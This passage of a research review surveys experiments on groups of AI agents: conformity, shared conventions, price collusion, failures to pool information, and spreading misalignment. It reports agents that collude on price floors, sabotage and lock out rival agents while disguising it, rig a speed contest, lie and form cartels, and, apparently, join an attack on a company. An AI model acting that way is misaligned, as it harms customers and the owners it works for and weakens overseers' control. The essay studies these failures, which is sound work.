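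Barrie and Törnberg are right that these experiments cannot show that models invent social coordination from nothing. They note that experiments with people have a similar problem, because economics students reach the textbook outcome more often than others do. This matters less to someone who deploys agents, because the group ends up on M regardless of where its members learned to coordinate.

### A thousand agents and a magnet

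Another study, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), used no points, partners or memory. Each agent had one of two meaningless labels, "k" or "z". One at a time, agents saw a list of everyone else's current labels and chose again. The prompt included no instruction to agree, and the software kept swapping the two labels to cancel any preference for a letter. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 under a slightly different title.

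Let m be the lead of one option, from −1 (nobody has it) to 1 (everybody does). The chance that an agent chooses that option is close to

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

where tanh is an S-shaped curve and β, the "majority force", measures how strongly a model follows the majority. Suppose 60 of 100 agents hold k, so that m is 0.2. With β at 0, the next agent tosses a coin. With β at 1 it chooses k about 60% of the time, and with β at 3 about 77%. Physicists use the same formula for a ferromagnet, in which each atom tends to point the way the others do and heat disturbs the alignment. A high β corresponds to a cold magnet.

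No lasting majority forms when β is below 1, and the change at that point is a phase transition of the kind described earlier. Full agreement requires a higher β, because even in a unanimous group, an agent that chooses again will pick the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents will therefore have about N × e^(−2β) dissenters, which is less than one only if β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N. This threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also falls as the group grows, which makes full agreement even harder in large groups.

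The study covered ten models: five versions of Claude, four of GPT, and Llama 3 70B. Agreement became impractical beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested. De Marzo and colleagues report that this limit on group size rises exponentially with a model's score on a general knowledge test. But the trend is based on few models, and GPT-4o had a much lower limit than GPT-4 Turbo despite being newer. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that every model followed the same law, but the preprint describes GPT-3.5 Turbo as an exception, which sometimes went against small majorities.

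Size was an obstacle here but not in the naming game, probably in part because a naming-game agent reads five past interactions however large the group is, while these agents had to read a list of up to 999 labels. In the ScienceAlert article *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, Öz (2026) also cautions against comparing these limits with the 150 to 300 people said to fit in a stable human group, since people coordinate through relationships and institutions.

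Following the majority becomes a safety problem when the majority is wrong. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine models, including GPT-5 mini, and 100 pairs of opinions. Models do have preferences here, so the formula becomes ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))], where h is the bias. With a β of 2 and an h of 0.2, an agent in an evenly split group picks its preferred opinion 69% of the time. But by the same formula, if the group starts almost united on the other opinion, about 94% of agents can remain on that side.

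Groups could get stuck in this way on more than 60% of the pairs for Gemma 3 27B, and on about 30% for the GPT model. In one run, 35 stubborn agents joined 50 ordinary Gemma agents and changed their opinion, and the ordinary agents kept the new opinion after the stubborn agents left. On the pair renewable versus non-renewable energy, however, the group returned to its original view.

"Misaligned" is a strong word for some of these results. It means that a group holds the opposite of the opinion it would choose from an even start, and some of the choices are trivial, such as cats or dogs. The agents also saw only other agents' opinions and were instructed to reply with only an opinion. Agents with evidence to consider, or time to reason, might conform less.

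### Networks, mixed groups and real agents

Ashery's agents could meet anyone in the group, but most real agents deal with a limited set of others. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed up to 100,000 simulated agents on networks. The agents made choices using probabilities that Flint's team had recorded from four models. The same word usually won on every network, but there were exceptions. For example, GPT-4o groups favoured "she" over "he" when anyone could meet anyone, but favoured "he" when each agent had only four partners.

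The network had a larger effect on critical mass. In networks where a few agents had many connections, overturning a convention took a median of 35% of the group when the committed agents were the least connected, 16% when they were placed at random, and 3% when they were the best connected. For most models, overturning a convention took a smaller share of committed agents in a network than in a group where everyone could meet, so the earlier figures may overstate how stable conventions are.

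The structure of a network can also stop a single convention from forming. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran Gemini 2.0 Flash agents on eight networks of 16 agents, each with three neighbours. More rival conventions survived in centralised networks, which had tight clusters and longer paths between them. When agents had a longer memory, these networks settled sooner, but on local conventions rather than a shared one. Decentralised networks settled more slowly when agents had a longer memory.

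All of these naming-game studies use copies of one model in each group. In 2025, Ashery and colleagues left mixed groups for future work. This gap matters because the favoured word depends on the model. Mixing models might cancel out their biases, split the group into camps, or let the model least likely to switch words determine the convention. Research on mixing agents with people has progressed further. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that people were less willing to adopt a partner's wording if they thought the partner was an AI, but that this reluctance weakened when agents made up a large share of the group.

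Evidence has also begun to appear outside the laboratory. In June 2026, thousands of AI agents discovered that they could edit a small public wiki and used it to help one another pass a timed test. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, found that agents chose names and page styles roughly in proportion to how common each was on the page they were viewing. Copying in proportion does not enlarge a lead, since an option that makes up 60% of the examples in view has a 60% chance of being chosen. This may be why each page was consistent but different from the others.

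### Testing the group

Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers must test alignment in groups of agents as well as in single agents. Their results support this conclusion when the single-agent test is the usual one, in which an agent with no history answers one question. That test would have found Llama 3.1 neutral between Q and M.

A tester can sometimes predict a group's behaviour from a single agent. In a game with two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can remember only 1,365 different histories. Flint and colleagues recorded a model's choice for each one and used those records to predict the group's behaviour. The predictions closely matched runs of the live model. This method works because the game is so small. An agent that reads email or edits software has too many possible histories to list, so a tester would have to run the group itself, at the size and with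 the connections it will have in use.

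## Claude agents in shared software, markets and groups, 2026

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), by the Frontier Red Team at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes how groups of Claude agents wrote software, set prices and made decisions together. These tasks are more realistic than the naming game. The evidence is uneven, with 120 runs per model in the experiment on conflicting tasks but only a sentence or two about a single run for some other results.

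### Hunting for flaws and building a game

In one experiment, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each had its own virtual machine, and all had the same instructions and shared a forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. Running on the Mythos Preview model, the group found 266 flaws. When Anthropic assigned separate agents to individual sections of the code, they found 21.

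Most of that gap comes from effort and scope. The group produced 27 million tokens (pieces of text), while the separate agents produced 6.5 million, and about half of the flaws the group found lay outside the core code that the separate agents were told to search. Within the core code, the group used roughly 200,000 tokens per flaw and the separate agents about 310,000. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on this measure, which seems fair given that one of the figures rests on 21 flaws. A better argument for coordination is that each method found flaws the other missed, with only 12 appearing on both lists. The coordinating agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

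Agents that write shared code have to deal with each other's mistakes, which agents hunting for flaws can mostly ignore. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. In groups of 80, the oldest models tested, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code. Few were merged, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their work. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

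### Eighteen branches with one name

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same time and 18 of them named their branch (a separate line of work on the shared code) "mvp-game-loop". These agents had the same model and nearly the same instructions but had barely had time to interact, whereas the collective bias in the naming game grew out of repeated interaction. In a writers' workshop, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. In another group, told to create something impressive, over half of the agents built either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents in this group ran into similar failures even though they could have warned each other.

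The tendency that produces shared branch names did more damage when Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,500.

Each agent had a good reason to ask more often. Suppose ten agents each send one request a second, and the system accepts one request at random each second. Each agent gets 10% of the places. If one agent starts sending 30 requests a second, it sends 30 of the 39 requests and gets 77% of the places. Once all ten do this, each is back to 10%, but the system must reject 299 requests a second, which may leave it less capacity for the jobs. If only one agent then went back to one request a second, it would get less than 0.5% of the places.

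Ten different agents could also fall into this trap, much as people overfish a lake. The problem is worse when the agents are alike, because they all discover the trick quickly and are all willing to use it. Computer networks often handle this by making each sender wait a random time after a failure, and longer after each further failure. The randomness matters because identical agents that all waited exactly one second would all retry at the same time.

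It is less certain how far this likeness extends beyond Claude. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes the forecasting experiment in which ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. A market of ten copies of a small Llama model answered 67.6% of questions correctly, slightly fewer than one copy alone, and 40 copies did no better. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for copies of the same model and 0.40 for different models, so mixing models reduced the shared error but left much of it. Part of the likeness came from training models to give answers people prefer. In a larger model with 70 billion parameters, this training raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75 but also made the model more accurate. All the questions were about common misconceptions, so the results may exaggerate how often models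 err together.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These correlations probably overstate how alike the models are. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising outcome makes all sensible forecasters err in the same direction, even if they have nothing else in common.

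Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, and changing the prompt produced more variety. They also criticise an earlier study of similarity for having no human answers to compare with. Anthropic's examples also lack a human comparison. It seems very unlikely that 18 of 30 programmers would independently type "mvp-game-loop", but many programmers who wanted to impress someone would build a ray tracer.

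### Price floors by the third round

Similarity between agents can make cooperation collapse. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the others but everyone loses if all do it, Claude agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same moment. In a market, however, they readily cooperated at the customers' expense.

Anthropic's market was a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product set prices and customers go to the cheapest. Three to eight agents took part, each with a wholesale cost of 10 and each trying to maximise its own profit. Economists expect sellers in such a market to undercut each other. Suppose three sellers charge 16 and split 90 customers equally. Each sells 30 units at a profit of 6 per unit and earns 180. A seller that cuts its price to 15.90 gets all 90 customers and earns 531. Its rivals then have the same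 reason to charge 15.80, and so on until the price is close to 10 and profits are small.

Repetition weakens this argument. If a price cut ends the high prices for good, the seller gains 531 once but gives up 180 in every round, so it does better to hold its price if the game lasts at least three rounds. With eight sellers, each one's share is only 67.50, and holding the price is better only if the game lasts at least eight rounds. Collusion should therefore be harder in a larger group.

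When the Claude agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One agent wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on price floors. Without a private channel, the agents used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching alone doesn't prove it, since sellers that compete fiercely also end up at the same price. Telling the two apart requires knowing how far above 10 the matched prices were, and that figure is missing.

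Other experiments make it more plausible that such agents can keep prices high without communicating. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that most standard pricing algorithms end up pricing identical products near cost, but language models could keep prices high when they saw the full record of rivals' prices and set a new price every round. When the models instead saw summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing only occasionally, prices fell towards cost. An auditor who looked only at the model and its prompt could miss this difference. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), a reminder in the prompt that lower prices can increase sales also brought prices down, though they stayed above the competitive level.

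Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested what happens when sellers differ, mainly using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1:

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two alike, both patient | 22% |
| One patient, one interested only in immediate profit | 10% |
| One with more data on rivals' prices than the other | 7% |
| One large model, one smaller model | 21% |
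| Three alike | 36% |
| Four alike | 11% |
| Five alike | 3% |

Differences in aims or information weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. A regulator who wanted diversity in a market would therefore have to consider which kind of diversity. Five sellers were enough to bring prices down almost to the competitive level. Anthropic doesn't break down its results by number of sellers, so it is unclear whether its agents colluded more successfully in large groups, perhaps because they could talk.

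Training also affects how willing agents are to collude. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a business simulation in which Claude lied to other agents and formed cartels. Anthropic attributed this to business-specific training and to training meant to make Claude resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8.

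### What four agents fail to tell each other

Suppose four interviewers must choose between two candidates, Ann and Ben. All four know three of Ann's strengths and one of Ben's. Each also knows one more of Ben's strengths that the others don't. Every interviewer sees three strengths against two and prefers Ann, although together they know five of Ben's strengths. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

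Anthropic gave groups of four agents problems of this type about hiring, investment and property, and let them discuss the options before voting. Across 400 discussions per model, a majority of the group voted for the better option about 85% of the time when the agents ran on Mythos 5, and between 17% and 36% of the time with other models. Random voting would have produced a majority for the better option 31% of the time. A single agent that had all the facts chose the better option nearly 100% of the time, so the difficulty was in pooling the facts, not in reasoning about them.

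*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) consistently found the same kind of failure and built a set of 65 such tasks to study it. People have the problem too. *Consilience* (2026) cites a review of human experiments in which groups talked far more about what everyone knew than about what only one member knew. It also warns that adding agents or rounds of discussion does not guarantee better reasoning.

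A second experiment shows why being more sceptical of an apparent consensus would not be enough on its own. An agent had to make decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted informants, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody told the agent that any informant might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy on the route task fell to about 62% for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Mythos 5.

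An agent that discounted every claim it couldn't confirm would do well against the liar. In the hiring example, though, it would also discount each interviewer who mentioned a new strength of Ben's, because nobody else could confirm it. An agent that believed everyone would credit those interviewers but also believe the liar. Agents need to tell which unconfirmed claims to trust, and making them more or less trusting in general would not give them that ability. Mythos 5 did well in both experiments, which suggests that agents can judge better without any new institution. This is in slight tension with Anthropic's conclusion that coordination doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence.

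### Three tasks that could not all succeed

In the experiment with the clearest conflict, three copies of a model had to translate the same Python program, each into a different language. The program ran on one shared machine, so at most one copy could finish the job as instructed. None of them knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for up to four hours each time.

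With every model, the agents soon took each other's changes for deliberate obstruction. They sabotaged each other's work, sometimes disguised what they were doing, and tried to lock each other out of the system. A test with one agent would not have revealed this behavior, because the agents were reacting to each other.

The models differed in how they ended the conflict. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent ended the conflict by force, locking the others out, or the conflict was never settled. Some runs ended because all but one agent gave up.

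The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents locked out their rivals and later undid it. A truce could also leave most of the owners without what they had asked for. Some Mythos 5 groups agreed to hold a speed contest between the languages. In one of these, the agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, planned criteria that looked neutral but were likely to favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and dropped their own users' instructions. Other truces seem more satisfactory, because the agents removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in.

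A LessWrong post that shares the report's title, *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, guesses that Anthropic deliberately trained Mythos 5 to cooperate. If so, the result is still encouraging, because it means that developers can teach agents to settle disputes. But it would be weaker evidence of how Mythos 5 behaves in conflicts unlike those in its training.

### Worse behaviour in groups

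*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks where the most profitable solution was unethical. Ten were consultancy projects based on cases brought by US federal agencies, such as one about discriminatory lending by a bank. The other two involved building software, one to recommend news and one to choose which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Teams of Opus 4.1 agents served the business goal better than a single agent did, but followed ethical standards less closely. For the consultancy projects, those standards came from Anthropic's published principles for Claude.

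Single agents refused some of the consultancy projects outright, but these refusals explained only about 22% of the difference in ethics scores. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also preferred the single agents' ethics, by 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The transcripts suggest why the teams did worse. When a manager divided up the work, agents with narrow tasks rarely considered ethics, and colleagues stopped emailing agents who raised concerns. Reviewers often approved work without checking it properly.

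This is some of the best evidence on whether aligning each agent is enough, and it is mixed. When Shen and colleagues switched to the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between teams and single agents almost vanished in the consultancy and hospital tasks. In the news task, both improved but the gap stayed the same. Tests with two GPT models showed no gap in most scenarios, though one of those models had low ethics scores even when working alone and the other struggled to work in a team at all.

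Bad behaviour might also spread from one agent to another. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead the agents that adopt them to pass them on. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and agents with a task of their own were less susceptible than idle ones. Newer and more capable models tended to resist better, with exceptions such as GPT-5.4. A short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune. On a real social network for AI agents, the team found several attempts to spread such ideas, but no evidence that they had been very successful. The team considers the risk real but currently limited, and Anderson reads the results as showing that it is easy to mitigate for now.

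That conclusion applies best to ideas that agents spread openly. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied biases that pass between agents through apparently unrelated text. Anderson expects these to be much harder to filter. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) found that models became more antisocial after playing games with other models, and that repeating their original instructions often made this worse. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found that auditing or removing agents' memories reduced the spread of bad goals but did not end it.

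Evidence also comes from outside designed experiments. Basu (2026), in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents meant to work independently on a cybersecurity test worked together instead, and roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on another company, Hugging Face.

### Forums, reputations and someone to appeal to

Anthropic's experiments used only Claude agents, usually with near-identical instructions and histories, and Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more. This lack of variety matters most for the results on similarity between agents. Begin and colleagues found that giving ten copies of a model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, cut the correlation between their errors from 0.60 to 0.44, so even a change of context can make errors less correlated. The lack of variety matters less for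 the conflict over the shared program, which arose because the tasks were incompatible. Agents from three different companies would have had the same problem, and perhaps more trouble recognising each other's motives.

For the job queue, Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and willingness to cooperate. Its own results justify that caution. The game-building agents had a forum, but the older models still produced hundreds of changes that nobody could use. In the pricing game, a communication channel let the sellers agree on price floors. A forum that the operator can read would be safer than a private one, although the agents also matched prices through a public board. A fixed limit on requests per agent, similar to the trading pause, would not depend on the agents' willingness to cooperate.

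Anthropic's other suggestions draw on human institutions. People who lie may lose their reputation, and people who suffer harm can go to court. Anthropic points out that agents start without a reputation, cannot take a dispute to court, and work with others who will not remember them. A record of past reliability would help with the lying informant, and might also help a group decide when to believe a lone member with an unusual fact. But an owner can copy an agent, give it a new purpose or replace it, so the record would have to be tied to something more lasting, such as the owner's account. Otherwise a dishonest agent could escape a bad record by starting afresh.

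A simple first form of recourse could be for an agent to stop and ask its owner what to do when it finds another agent undoing its work. In the translation experiment, this would have revealed the conflicting instructions within minutes, if the three owners had been available and willing to talk to each other.
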